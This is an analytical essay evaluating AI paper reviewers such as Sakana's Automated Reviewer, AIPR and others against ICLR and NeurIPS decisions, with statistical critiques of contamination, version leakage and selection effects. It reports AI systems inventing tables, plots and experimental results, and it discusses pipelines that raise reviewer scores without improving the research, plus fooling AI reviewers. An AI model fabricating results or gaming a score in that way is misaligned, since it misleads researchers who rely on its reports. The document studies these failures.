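Comparing the Automated Reviewer on ICLR papers with human reviewers on NeurIPS papers assumes that the two conferences' decisions are about equally predictable. If ICLR's committees were more consistent, their decisions would have been easier to predict. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not exact", but say it is "the only possible comparison" because only ICLR releases all its decisions and NeurIPS 2021 is the only modern experiment with two committees.

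Another way to get a human baseline is to use the several reviews ICLR publishes of each paper. How much they differ can be used to estimate what a second committee would have decided. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fitted a model to ICLR's first-round scores and simulated the conference twice with different reviewers, accepting the top 32% of papers by average score each time. With the level of noise in 2025 scores, the second run accepted 53.6% of the papers accepted in the first.

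That figure converts into the measures used above. Out of 1,000 papers, each run accepts 320, and both runs accept 172 of the same papers. The second run therefore accepts 54% of the papers the first accepted and 22% of those it rejected. Its accuracy is 70%, and its balanced accuracy is 0.66, the same as the Automated Reviewer's for 2025. This is a simulation based on scores from before the discussion period, so it can't replace an experiment with two real committees. But it doesn't suggest that the NeurIPS benchmark was unfairly low.

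*The Review Lottery* (2026) also supports this. It estimated the noise in ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 and simulated pairs of three-reviewer committees. The paired committees disagreed about as often as the real committees at NeurIPS in 2021.

The 2025 test set apparently leaves out withdrawn papers, since 44% of its papers were accepted and ICLR accepted about 43% of the 2025 papers that received a decision. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew a quarter of the papers reviewed that year, including 56% of the lowest-scoring tenth. Leaving these out gave the Automated Reviewer fewer easy rejections, so in this respect its task was harder than that of the committees in the NeurIPS experiment. Authors in that experiment withdrew only 13% of papers, probably because having two committees gave them two chances of acceptance.

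### What the model could have known beforehand

A model whose training data included the decision on a paper can repeat that decision without evaluating the paper. Lu and colleagues used papers from 2025 to check for such contamination. Balanced accuracy fell from 69% on the older papers to 66% on the 2025 papers. They conclude that contamination may exist but had "at most, a minimal effect".

The data don't support quite such a firm conclusion. Given the sizes of the two samples, the three-point drop has a margin of error of almost five points, so the true drop could be zero or nearly eight points.

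Some of the drop in accuracy may also have a cause other than memory. Arbuzov and colleagues found that ICLR papers became harder to tell apart between 2023 and 2025, as reviewers gave fewer clearly high scores and more papers bunched around the acceptance threshold. In their simulations, the share of accepted papers that a second run would accept again fell from 56.4% to 53.6%. By the same conversion, that lowers balanced accuracy from 68% to 66%, so a reviewer with no memory of any decision might well have lost a point or two.

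A more direct check is to ask the model what it remembers. In 2024, Lu and colleagues gave language models the openings of old ICLR reviews and found that the models were far from reproducing the rest. This is evidence that the models had not memorised the reviews, but a model could still recall that a well-known paper appeared at ICLR. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) uses prompts that would detect this. In a fresh session with no search tools, the model is given a title and asked for the authors, the venue and a specific result that nobody could guess from the title. Removing every older paper that o4-mini recognises would give a cleaner estimate than comparing different years.

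A bigger worry is that the accepted and rejected papers were different kinds of versions. In 2024, Lu and colleagues disclosed that they had used the original submissions of rejected papers but the final versions of accepted ones, because OpenReview had only those. Only final versions carry author names, and *PaperScorer* (2026) found names in all of the accepted papers in this dataset and essentially none of the rejected ones. The final versions of ICLR papers also name the conference in a header on each page. A program could therefore separate the accepted papers from the rejected ones almost perfectly by checking only for author names or this header.

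GPT-4o evidently didn't do this, since it rejected 76% of the accepted papers in its own verdicts. The Automated Reviewer of 2026 doesn't seem to do it either, since it accepted half of the papers ICLR rejected. But smaller effects are possible. Authors often improve a paper in response to its reviews, so the final version may be clearer and better supported than the one the committee judged. A famous laboratory's name under the title may also help.

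It is unclear from the description of the 2026 test whether this problem remains. The reviewer received the raw text of each PDF, but the description doesn't specify which version of the accepted papers was used or mention any step that removed headers or author names. The 2025 set can't rule out the problem, because accepted papers from 2025 would have the same advantage as older ones. If the final versions helped, the Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy on papers as submitted would be lower than 0.66.

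Researchers can avoid the problem with some effort. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) cropped the page headers of ICLR 2026 papers and removed author names, acknowledgments and reference lists. It also searched the Internet Archive for copies saved during the review period and recovered the reviewed versions of 16 accepted papers.

### How newer reviewers do

In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) avoids both problems in a test of AIPR, a commercial reviewing system, on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The system read the same PDFs that the human reviewers had seen, and ICLR released its decisions after the training data of the system's models ended. Georgantas, who founded the company behind AIPR, published the analysis plan before comparing any score with a decision.

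With the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini, AIPR had an AUC of 0.82, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the average human score. With the full GPT-5.4 model, on 100 of the papers, the AUC was 0.87 and the correlation was 0.60. So a language model can separate accepted from rejected papers quite well without names, headers or memory of the outcome.

The difference between 0.82 and the Automated Reviewer's 0.65 is not a reliable measure of progress, because the lower number probably comes from verdicts, as noted above, and the AIPR sample was easier. Georgantas made orals, the conference's top tier, a third of the accepted papers in the sample so that each tier had enough papers. Orals are easier to tell apart from rejected papers than typical accepted papers are.

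Most of AIPR's ability came from the underlying model. Georgantas gave GPT-5.4 the same PDFs with a one-paragraph request for a score from 0 to 100, and it reached an AUC of 0.80. AIPR reached 0.87, but the difference could be due to chance. When Georgantas counted every score of 60 or more as an acceptance, the simple prompt had a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 51% for AIPR. AIPR gave nearly every paper more than 60, so its verdicts at that threshold were barely better than chance, even though it ranked the papers well.

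Newer models still apply very different acceptance thresholds. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers judged the same 150 papers. Anthropic's Haiku rated 7% of them "weak accept" or higher, while two others did so for 99%. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions in 2026.

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built a reviewer to guide the automatic revision of rejected papers. On 650 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026, its verdicts matched the conference's decisions 76.2% of the time, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.571 with the average human score. For another system, Stanford Reviewer, the figures were 71.1% and 0.51. These results use the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. When Vats and colleagues switched their reviewer to MiniMax M2.7, its agreement with the conference's decisions fell to 67.2%.

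An agreement rate of 76.2% is higher than the Automated Reviewer's 63% to 65%, but it means little without the share of accepted papers in the sample. Only 50 of the 650 papers come from 2026, so the models' training data may have included many of the decisions. In part of the sample, the availability of source files apparently also hints at the decision. Vats and colleagues took ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers from a collection called DeepReview, and the *PaperScorer* audit found that its 2024 part includes source files for 79% of accepted papers but only 41% of rejected ones. This would matter only if their reviewer had access to the files or to some trace of them.

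Researchers have also begun to measure how often an AI reviewer gives the same paper the same score. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, describes an October 2026 study in which Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had AI reviewers score 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. For two other OpenAI models, the figure was in the low thirties. Depending on the model, the ten scores stayed within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

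Voss presents this as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but human reviewers do poorly at it too. In the ICLR 2025 scores that Arbuzov and colleagues analysed, the variance among reviews of the same paper was 2.05, so two reviewers typically differed by about two points. The AI reviewers' scores varied much less, though one point can still change the verdict on a paper near the threshold, as many ICLR papers are.

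A reviewer can also give consistent scores without being accurate. On ten papers that Georgantas scored repeatedly, AIPR's scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.7 points out of 100, compared with 2.8 for the one-paragraph prompt. Neither was clearly better than the other at separating accepted from rejected papers.

### What agreement with a noisy committee can establish

Committees disagree so often that it may seem meaningless to match them. It isn't, as some simple algebra shows. Call the average opinion of a very large number of committees *Q*, one committee's score *C*, and the automated reviewer's score *A*. If the errors in *A* and *C* are unrelated, then

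correlation(*A*, *C*) = correlation(*A*, *Q*) × correlation(*Q*, *C*).

The same formula applies to two committees, so the correlation between their scores is the square of correlation(*Q*, *C*). At NeurIPS the two committees' average scores had a correlation of about 0.58, so one committee's score has a correlation of about 0.76 (the square root of 0.58) with the average opinion. If an automated reviewer's scores also had a correlation of 0.58 with a committee's, their correlation with the average opinion would be 0.76 too. The automated reviewer would then be as good a guide to what the field thinks of a paper as a committee of several people. The comparison with ICLR suggests that the Automated Reviewer's verdicts are roughly that good, if the final versions didn't help it much.

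Noise also limits how high any reviewer can score. In the simulation of ICLR 2025 by Arbuzov and colleagues, 65% of the accepted papers belonged in the top 32% by quality. They define quality as whatever the reviewers of a paper have in common. A judge who knew each paper's quality exactly would match the conference's decisions only about 77% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. Real decisions may be somewhat more predictable because they follow a discussion. But if a new reviewer matched ICLR 85% of the time on a representative sample, the first thing to check would be whether it had already learned the outcomes.

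The algebra depends on the errors being unrelated, and they may not be. If human reviewers and language models both overrate polished writing or fashionable topics, they will agree more without either being right. Arbuzov and colleagues give an example from ICLR's discussion period, when reviewers who gave low scores often raise them towards their colleagues' scores. When they simulated these changes for 2025 without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers, the correlation between two reviewers' scores rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

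Even if the errors are unrelated, a single verdict from the Automated Reviewer is weak evidence, and an "accept" is weaker evidence than a "reject". Before the Automated Reviewer reads one of the older papers, the chance that ICLR accepted it is 35%. That chance rises to 50% after an "accept" and falls to 14% after a "reject". For the 2025 papers, the corresponding figures are 44%, 56% and 22%. Georgantas found a similar pattern with AIPR, which was most reliable at the bottom of its scale. ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth, compared with half of the whole sample. The Automated Reviewer is therefore better suited to screening out weak papers than to confirming that papers are good.

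These probabilities hold for papers like those in the test, which people had judged worth submitting to ICLR. Georgantas found that many of the weak papers AIPR had overrated were competently written. The human reviewers had rejected them because the contribution was too small, or because of a defect that AIPR couldn't detect without running an experiment or checking a proof. A pipeline that writes fluently about experiments that may have gone wrong could produce many more papers of that kind than ICLR receives, and the Automated Reviewer's false positive rate on them could be well above 52%.

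## The reviewer's scores for the system's own papers

Lu and colleagues use the Automated Reviewer's scores as evidence for three claims about their system. In 2024 they reported that it could write papers that exceed a top conference's acceptance threshold. In 2026 they added that newer language models write better papers, and that papers improve when the system can run more experiments. Outside reviewers judged only the three workshop papers, so the claims otherwise depend on whether a score means the same thing for a generated paper as for the human-written papers in the ICLR tests.

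### Newer models and more experiments

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with language models released between mid-2023 and mid-2025, from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and plotted the average score of each model's papers against the model's release date. A straight line fits the data with an R² of 0.517 (p < 0.00001), so release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Sakana AI calls the result a "clear scaling law". In machine learning, that term usually means a formula that predicts a model's error from its size or computing budget over several orders of magnitude, which is a much stronger result than a linear fit over two years of release dates.

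The plot has 13 points, each averaging six papers for the template-free version (two write-ups for each of three ideas) or three for the template-based version. If the R² describes the fit to these 13 averages, the p-value should be about 0.006. The published p-value is below 0.00001, which would take about 30 independent observations, so the calculation probably counted papers or reviews separately. But six papers by one model share its release date and its other peculiarities, so they aren't six independent tests of the trend. The trend would probably be significant either way, but the evidence is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

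The plot also combines the two versions of the system. If the older models ran mostly in the template-based version, part of the rise could come from the change in pipeline. The direction of the trend is still hardly in doubt, since newer models write better code and leave fewer documents unfinished. However, the scores can't separate better research from better presentation.

In the computing-budget experiment, Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and allowed 4, 8, 16 or 32 nodes, where a node is one attempt at writing and running an experiment. Half of the nodes went to the main research stage and half to the ablations that follow it. To make the budgets comparable, they saved the results of the main stage and, for the smaller budgets, picked the best of only the first two, four or eight attempts and reran the final stage from there. The average scores rose with the budget, but all were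 between roughly 3.2 and 4.0 on the scale from 1 to 10.

The plot gives a sample size of 30 for each budget. These are five reviews each of six papers, which in turn come from three ideas. Lu and colleagues calculated the error bars as if all 30 scores were independent:

reported standard error = √(total variance / 30).

But five reviews of a weak paper will all tend to be low, and two papers on a poor idea will probably both suffer from it. A calculation that allows for this is

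standard error = √(variance between ideas / 3 + variance between papers on the same idea / 6 + variance between reviews of the same paper / 30).

If each of the three sources contributes a third of the variance, the correct standard error is more than twice the reported one. More reviews would shrink the reported error bars further without adding information about how the system performs on other ideas.

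In one respect, the comparison between budgets is better than these error bars suggest, because the system apparently worked on the same three ideas at every budget, so differences between the ideas largely cancel out. But with only three ideas, one that benefited a lot from extra experiments could produce most of the rise. The ideas also come from a narrow area, since the template-free runs behind both plots used Waterbirds and CelebA, two image datasets that researchers use to study whether a model relies on misleading cues.

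Lu and colleagues conclude that papers by recent models approach "borderline acceptability" for workshops. They treat a conference score of 4, "borderline reject", as roughly the borderline for a workshop, but note that the two don't map exactly.

### The same papers under two reviewers

The claim about top conferences comes from the 2024 preprint. Lu and colleagues ran the template-based system on three subjects: diffusion models, small language models, and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Four language models wrote the papers, and the GPT-4o reviewer scored them. Like the preprint, the supplement to the 2026 article has a table of scores for each subject, but its scores are lower.

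| Subject | Writing model | Papers, 2024 | Mean | Best | Papers, 2026 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 3.82 | 6 | 37 | 2.97 | 4 |
| Diffusion | GPT-4o | 16 | 3.70 | 5 | 16 | 2.81 | 3 |
| Diffusion | DeepSeek Coder | 31 | 3.32 | 5 | 28 | 2.61 | 3 |
| Diffusion | Llama 3.1 405B | 21 | 2.30 | 3 | 20 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 4.05 | 5 | 19 | 2.89 | 3 |
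| Language | GPT-4o | 16 | 3.25 | 5 | 15 | 2.60 | 3 |
| Language | DeepSeek Coder | 23 | 3.21 | 4 | 19 | 2.63 | 3 |
| Language | Llama 3.1 405B | 21 | 2.31 | 3 | 19 | 1.16 | 2 |
| Grokking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 3.44 | 5 | 25 | 3.40 | 5 |
| Grokking | GPT-4o | 13 | 2.92 | 3 | 12 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Grokking | DeepSeek Coder | 36 | 3.13 | 4 | 32 | 2.81 | 4 |
| Grokking | Llama 3.1 405B | 30 | 2.00 | 3 | 27 | 1.11 | 2 |

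These are almost certainly the same papers, scored again by the newer reviewer. The number of ideas and the approximate cost are identical for all twelve combinations of subject and model, and the three papers that the supplement prints in full also appear in the preprint. The number of papers fell from 290 to 269. The column heading changed from "completed" to "compiled" papers, so Lu and colleagues may have dropped some that didn't produce a usable PDF.

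The average score across all papers fell from 3.13 to 2.44. The loss of 21 papers can't explain the drop, because scores fell even where the number of papers stayed the same. In 2024, only Claude's diffusion papers included one with a 6, which Lu and colleagues used as the acceptance threshold. The newer reviewer gave no diffusion paper more than 4 and no paper on any subject more than 5. The claim that the system could exceed a top conference's threshold therefore depended on which reviewer gave the scores. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues write that the system "cannot yet meet the standards of top-tier publications".

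The fall in the generated papers' scores is surprising because the newer reviewer is more lenient on human papers. At the error rates Lu and colleagues measured, it would accept about 58 of every 100 older ICLR papers, compared with about 42 for the GPT-4o reviewer with its threshold of 6. Nobody could have predicted the fall from the ICLR tests alone. The lower scores may well be an improvement, because Lu and colleagues consider most of the generated papers well short of conference standard.

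The scores are more reliable for ranking the writing models. Claude comes first and Llama last on all three subjects under both reviewers, and only GPT-4o and DeepSeek change places, on language modelling, where they were nearly tied. Lu and colleagues also found Claude's papers the best when they read them. But the largest differences come from obvious faults, since papers by Llama and DeepSeek often lacked whole sections or results. The averages also leave out ideas that never became papers. GPT-4o produced only 16 diffusion papers from 51 ideas, and the failures did not lower its average.

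Comparisons between subjects are less stable. Claude's language-modelling papers had the highest average score of its three subjects in 2024 and the lowest in 2026. Language modelling is the subject where leaked information could make a failed experiment look excellent. The newer reviewer may have penalized such results more, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

### From human papers to generated ones

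Generated papers can have faults that are unusual in human ones. An early version of The AI Scientist sometimes invented a table of ablation results because its prompt called for one, until Lu and colleagues told it to report only results it had observed. It also had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger, and sometimes changed a metric and then compared the new result with a baseline measured the old way. A reviewer can agree with ICLR's decisions fairly often without having to detect such faults.

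Lu and colleagues described faults in some of the ten papers they highlighted in 2024, which allows a rough check of the reviewer's scores. A paper on grokking and data compression contained an invented plot and had no related-work section, and it scored 3. A paper that adjusted a model's learning rate with an algorithm Lu and colleagues considered unsuitable also scored 3. But a score of 5 didn't rule out serious faults. Another grokking paper scored 5 without a related-work section. *StyleFusion*, a paper on language models that adapt to different writing styles, also scored 5, although it didn't explain where its style labels came from and its code appears to have assigned them at random at every training step.

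In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether AI reviewers can judge generated papers as well as human ones, and they have since updated the study with models from 2026. They first checked three AI reviewers on 100 ICLR submissions, half of which had been accepted. The reviewer based on GPT-5.5 matched 80% of ICLR's decisions, the one based on Gemini 3.1 Pro 78%, and the one based on DeepSeek V4 Pro 66%. This test was easier than the Automated Reviewer's because Li and colleagues left out submissions with borderline scores.

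Li and colleagues then took 100 human papers from ICLR and had DeepSeek models write a paper on the same topic as each. To save money, the system predicted its experimental results instead of running the experiments. They capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper, so that the generated papers couldn't gain an advantage by inventing larger ones.

| Reviewer | Mean score, human papers | Mean score, generated papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, generated papers |
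|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

None of the generated papers deserved acceptance as experimental research, since nobody had done the experiments. Yet all three reviewers accepted more than half of them. Human reviewers would also have trouble detecting invented results from a paper alone, so this isn't only a weakness of AI reviewers. But these acceptances show that a reviewer can do well on human-written papers and still accept most of a set of papers with invented results.

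Li and colleagues also asked people with graduate training in computer science to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the generated paper, without telling them who had written which paper. The people did not share the AI reviewers' preference. Of their 30 judgments, 17 favoured the human paper, 10 favoured the generated one, and 3 were ties. These are too few judgments to establish that people prefer the human papers. Choosing the most extreme pairs also exaggerates the disagreement between the people and the AI reviewers, because part of an extreme difference is usually chance.

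Style may explain some of the gap. When Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite 40% of a human paper while keeping its content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. If newer models write more fluently, the same effect could explain part of the trend in the Automated Reviewer's scores across model release dates.

The Automated Reviewer's scores don't show strong favouritism towards OpenAI's models, although it has always run on one and OpenAI models wrote some of the papers it scored. Claude's papers scored higher than GPT-4o's on every subject under both reviewers. In the test by Li and colleagues, the DeepSeek reviewer rated DeepSeek's papers an average of 0.17 points above human ones, while GPT-5.5 rated them 0.33 points above. These results don't rule out a general preference for machine-written text, or a smaller preference for a model's own style.

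Evidence from real conferences suggests a simpler explanation: reviewers who use a language model are more lenient towards weak papers, whoever wrote them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and estimated from word frequencies which texts people had written with substantial help from a language model. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, reviewers who used such help scored papers written without it 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers written with it 0.63 points higher. The papers written with help were weaker on average, and once the analysis allowed for quality, reviewers who used a language model no longer gave them special treatment.

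Reviews written entirely by a language model were worse at this, with scores so close together that they hardly separated good papers from bad. A reviewer like that would overrate a pipeline's weak papers even if it had no preference for machine-written text. The study mostly covers human papers with some machine-written text, so it can't rule out a preference for fully generated papers.

Leniency also depends on the model. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. The 2026 Automated Reviewer doesn't seem to be among the lenient reviewers when it scores the template-based system's papers, which it gave an average of 2.44.

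### When few papers deserve acceptance

Suppose that 5 of every 100 generated papers deserve acceptance, and that the Automated Reviewer is as accurate on them as on the ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024. It would accept about 4 of those 5, but also about 43 of the other 95, so only about 9% of its acceptances would be right. A human committee with the error rates from NeurIPS would accept 2 or 3 of the deserving papers and 16 of the others, so about 13% of its acceptances would be right.

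| Share of papers that deserve acceptance | Automated Reviewer's acceptances that are right | Human committee's acceptances that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 9% | 13% |
| 20% | 32% | 41% |

The committee does better here because it is stricter. Acceptance by either kind of reviewer roughly doubles or triples the chance that a paper is good, which isn't enough when that chance was small.

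The error rates may also be higher or lower for generated papers. In the 2026 tables, only Claude's 25 grokking papers include any with a score of 5. If a score of 5 or more counts as an acceptance, the reviewer would accept at most 9% of the 269 papers, far fewer than the 45% of rejected ICLR papers that it accepted. It evidently rejects most papers with obvious faults. But the papers with invented results in *LLM-REVal* had acceptance rates of 56% to 71%. If the Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 60% of undeserving papers, only about 7% of its acceptances would be right in the 5% case.

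A pipeline could move from the first case to the second as its writing improves. Its papers would then score higher even if its experiments were no more reliable.

### An independent test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template-based version with GPT-4o as its language model. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They supplied a simple recommendation algorithm, a small dataset of film ratings and two starting ideas, and the system added ten more ideas.

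The system's novelty check passed all twelve ideas. One of them was micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small portions of data at a time. Another was a method from the researchers' own earlier work, which they had supplied as a starting idea. Papers on that method, under the same name, were in the database the system searched. Beel and colleagues attribute the failure to matching keywords without understanding the literature.

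Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven led to papers. Four of these contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". One experiment was meant to compare several settings of a testing method, but the code used the same setting throughout and never ran the standard method again for comparison. The paper nevertheless made the new method look more accurate than the standard one, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. Another paper presented a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as progress on energy use, although memory use had risen.

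The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers. The system's developers could fairly cite this as evidence that the reviewer doesn't automatically accept the pipeline's papers. It also made some valid criticisms, such as the use of a single small dataset and weak theoretical justification. But it didn't catch the strongest reasons for rejection, which were missing sections, repeated text and flawed results.

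The seven rejections are also weak evidence that the reviewer could tell these papers from better ones. Beel and colleagues gave the same reviewer ten human-written papers, five accepted and five rejected by their venues, and it rejected nine. A reviewer that rejects 90% of papers regardless of quality would reject seven in a row almost half of the time. The only human-written paper it accepted was one its venue had rejected, so it must have rejected all five accepted papers, although Beel and colleagues write that it rejected four of them. GPT-4o's own verdicts in the ICLR tests were also strict.

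The test covers one topic, one dataset and seven papers from a version that Sakana AI has since replaced, so its failure rates don't describe newer systems. The more lasting finding is that the reviewer can correctly reject a paper and still miss its main faults.

### The denoising paper

Lu and colleagues made a similar comparison for "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", the diffusion paper whose enlarged input was in effect not enlarged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote it in 2024. The paper's model had one branch for overall structure and another, which took the enlarged input, for local detail. A further network adjusted the balance between them. Lu and colleagues found that the paper's main numbers matched the experiment logs. On a dataset of points in the shape of a dinosaur, the new method reduced the error measure by 12.8%.

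They also found several faults, which the printed review covers only in part.

| What Lu and colleagues found | In the printed review? |
|---|---|
| The local branch used only two dimensions of its enlarged input | No |
| The method may work for a different reason from the one given | Partly, in a request for more theory |
| The paper called a worse result an improvement | No |
| The paper named the wrong hardware | No, and the text gave no way to tell |
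| The bibliography had only nine entries | No |
| The experiments used only simple two-dimensional data | Yes |
| The method needed much more computing time | Yes, but the paper admitted this itself |

Lu and colleagues credit the reviewer with a question about how the enlargement affects the local branch, which would have come close to identifying the coding error. That question isn't in the printed review, though it may have appeared in one of the five reviews it was based on. In the 2026 supplement's code, the local branch does use the whole enlarged input, but the text still describes the error. The code printed in 2024 matches the text.

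The GPT-4o reviewer gave the paper 5, and the newer reviewer, if it scored the same paper, gave it 4 at most. Both scores seem reasonable for a paper that Lu and colleagues compare to the work of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but not fully explain why it works. They suspect that the gain comes from two networks specialising in different inputs, a design known as a mixture of experts, and suggest studying that next. They base this on the code and their knowledge of the field, and nothing in the score or the printed review points to it.

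## What happens when papers are improved or chosen by a reviewer's score

Developers can use a reviewer's score in three ways. They can report it, as Lu and colleagues did when they compared versions of The AI Scientist. They can generate many papers and keep the one with the highest score. Or they can try to raise the score, either by revising a paper until it scores higher or by training the paper-writing model to get higher scores.

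A reviewer must be more reliable for choosing papers than for reporting average scores, and more reliable still for guiding revision or training. When developers average the scores of many papers, random errors largely cancel out, and a reviewer that is too generous can still show which version of a system is better if it is equally generous to both. Errors don't cancel when developers keep only the top paper, because a paper that the reviewer overrates is more likely to come first. Revision and training can also produce papers with faults that were rare in the papers used to test the reviewer.

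### Keeping the best of many papers

A short calculation shows how much selection inflates a score. Let *S* be a paper's score and *Q* its quality, both in standard deviations from the average. Suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution, so that each forms a bell curve, and that their correlation is *r*. Then

*Q* = *rS* + *e*,

where *e* is the part of the quality that the score doesn't reflect. Among papers with any given score, *e* averages zero. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of *n* papers looks only at the scores, so *e* still averages zero for the chosen paper. Therefore

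expected quality of the chosen paper = *r* × expected highest score among *n* papers.

The highest of 10 scores is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.51 above. The reviewer that Vats and colleagues built had a correlation of 0.57 with the average human score on ICLR papers. With that correlation, the expected human score of the reviewer's top paper is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean when it chooses from 10 papers, and 1.43 when it chooses from 100. The last column of the table uses 0.18, the correlation that Lu and colleagues found for the GPT-4o version of the Automated Reviewer.

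| Papers generated | Expected score of the best | Expected quality if *r* = 0.57 | Expected quality if *r* = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.43 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.85 | 0.58 |

So selection helps. With the better reviewer, the highest-scoring of 100 papers has an expected quality above that of 92% of the pool. But the gap between the selected paper's score and its quality grows with the number of papers, from 0.66 for 10 papers to 1.08 for 100. A developer who publishes the score used to select a paper overstates its quality, and readers can correct for this only if they know how many papers the developer discarded.

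The calculation is probably too optimistic for a real pipeline. It assumes that the papers are independent, but ten write-ups of one experiment share most of their merits and faults, so they differ less in quality. It also uses a correlation from ICLR submissions, which vary widely in quality. If a pipeline's papers varied only half as much and the reviewer's errors stayed the same size, *r* would fall from 0.57 to 0.33. The calculation also defines quality as the average human score, which is only a proxy for how good a paper is.

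The bell curves are most likely to mislead at the top, where selection happens. Suppose 2 papers in 100 report spectacular results because test data leaked into training, and the reviewer scores these papers above all others. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 10 papers will pick one of these flawed papers 18% of the time. With 100 papers this rises to 87%, so generating more papers makes the chosen paper worse.

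Better models raise *r*. In *InsightPro* (2026), three human experts scored 72 machine-generated research ideas, and the correlation between experts was 0.57. The correlation with the experts was 0.43 for the weakest AI judge, Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. By the formula above, that difference raises the expected quality of the idea a judge scores highest out of 10 from 0.66 to 0.91. Among both the experts and the AI judges, agreement was lowest on soundness, which is hard to judge from an idea alone.

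Developers can get a fairer estimate by having a second reviewer that played no part in the choice score the chosen paper. If both reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.57 with quality and their errors are unrelated, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.57², or about 0.32. The second reviewer would then give the best of 10 papers an average of 0.50, and dividing by 0.57 recovers the true quality of 0.88. But a second reviewer corrects only for errors it doesn't share with the first. If they share some errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.6, the second score would average 0.92, and the same calculation would suggest a quality of 1.62.

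### Why revision is harder on the reviewer

Unlike selection, revision changes the papers. Suppose a revision raises a paper's quality by Δ*Q* and also adds Δ*B* to its score through other features the reviewer rewards. The score rises by Δ*Q* + Δ*B*, and the share of the gain that is real is Δ*Q* / (Δ*Q* + Δ*B*). This share depends on what the revision changed, so it can be low even when score and quality are highly correlated across existing papers.

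In papers by human authors, for example, thorough ablation tables tend to go with careful experiments, so a reviewer that rewards the tables will agree with human reviewers fairly often. A system that learns to add tables without doing more careful experiments breaks this connection. Once many papers have such tables, the reviewer's scores depend less on quality, so *r* itself falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target.

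*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) reports that, for two published programs that predict whether a conference will accept a paper, agreement on how to rank papers doesn't show whether they agree about the effect of editing a paragraph. The acceptance predictor in *PaperScorer* did only slightly worse when its developers compressed each paper into a single image, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on fine detail. Ananya reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026) that authors can also fool AI reviewers with papers written for that purpose.

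### Whether the gains carry over to another reviewer

Two systems from 2026 revise papers with the help of one AI reviewer and then use another to score the results. In both cases the second is Stanford Reviewer, and neither system has access to Stanford Reviewer's reviews during revision.

| System and stage | Reviewer that guided the revision | Held-out reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| AppliedScientist, original papers | 5.37 | 5.50 |
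| AppliedScientist, best revision | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| ScientistTwo, first draft | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| ScientistTwo, after one round | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| ScientistTwo, after two rounds | 7.6 | 5.7 |

AppliedScientist, by Vats and colleagues, revises papers that people have already written. They chose 30 ICLR papers with public code, 25 of them rejected and 5 accepted as borderline. Over five rounds, the system edits the code, runs new experiments and rewrites the paper, but it must keep the paper's central idea. After each round, the guiding reviewer reads the new manuscript without seeing earlier versions or scores, searches the literature and writes a review for the next round. The whole process costs about $65 per paper.

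In the main test, the original human reviews guided the first round and the AI reviewer guided the rest. The guiding reviewer's average score rose by 1.16 points and the held-out reviewer's by 0.65, or 56% as much. Vats and colleagues conclude that the gains are genuine and don't come from fitting the paper to one reviewer. The held-out scores support the more modest conclusion that at least part of the gains is genuine, though a point on one reviewer's scale may not equal a point on the other's.

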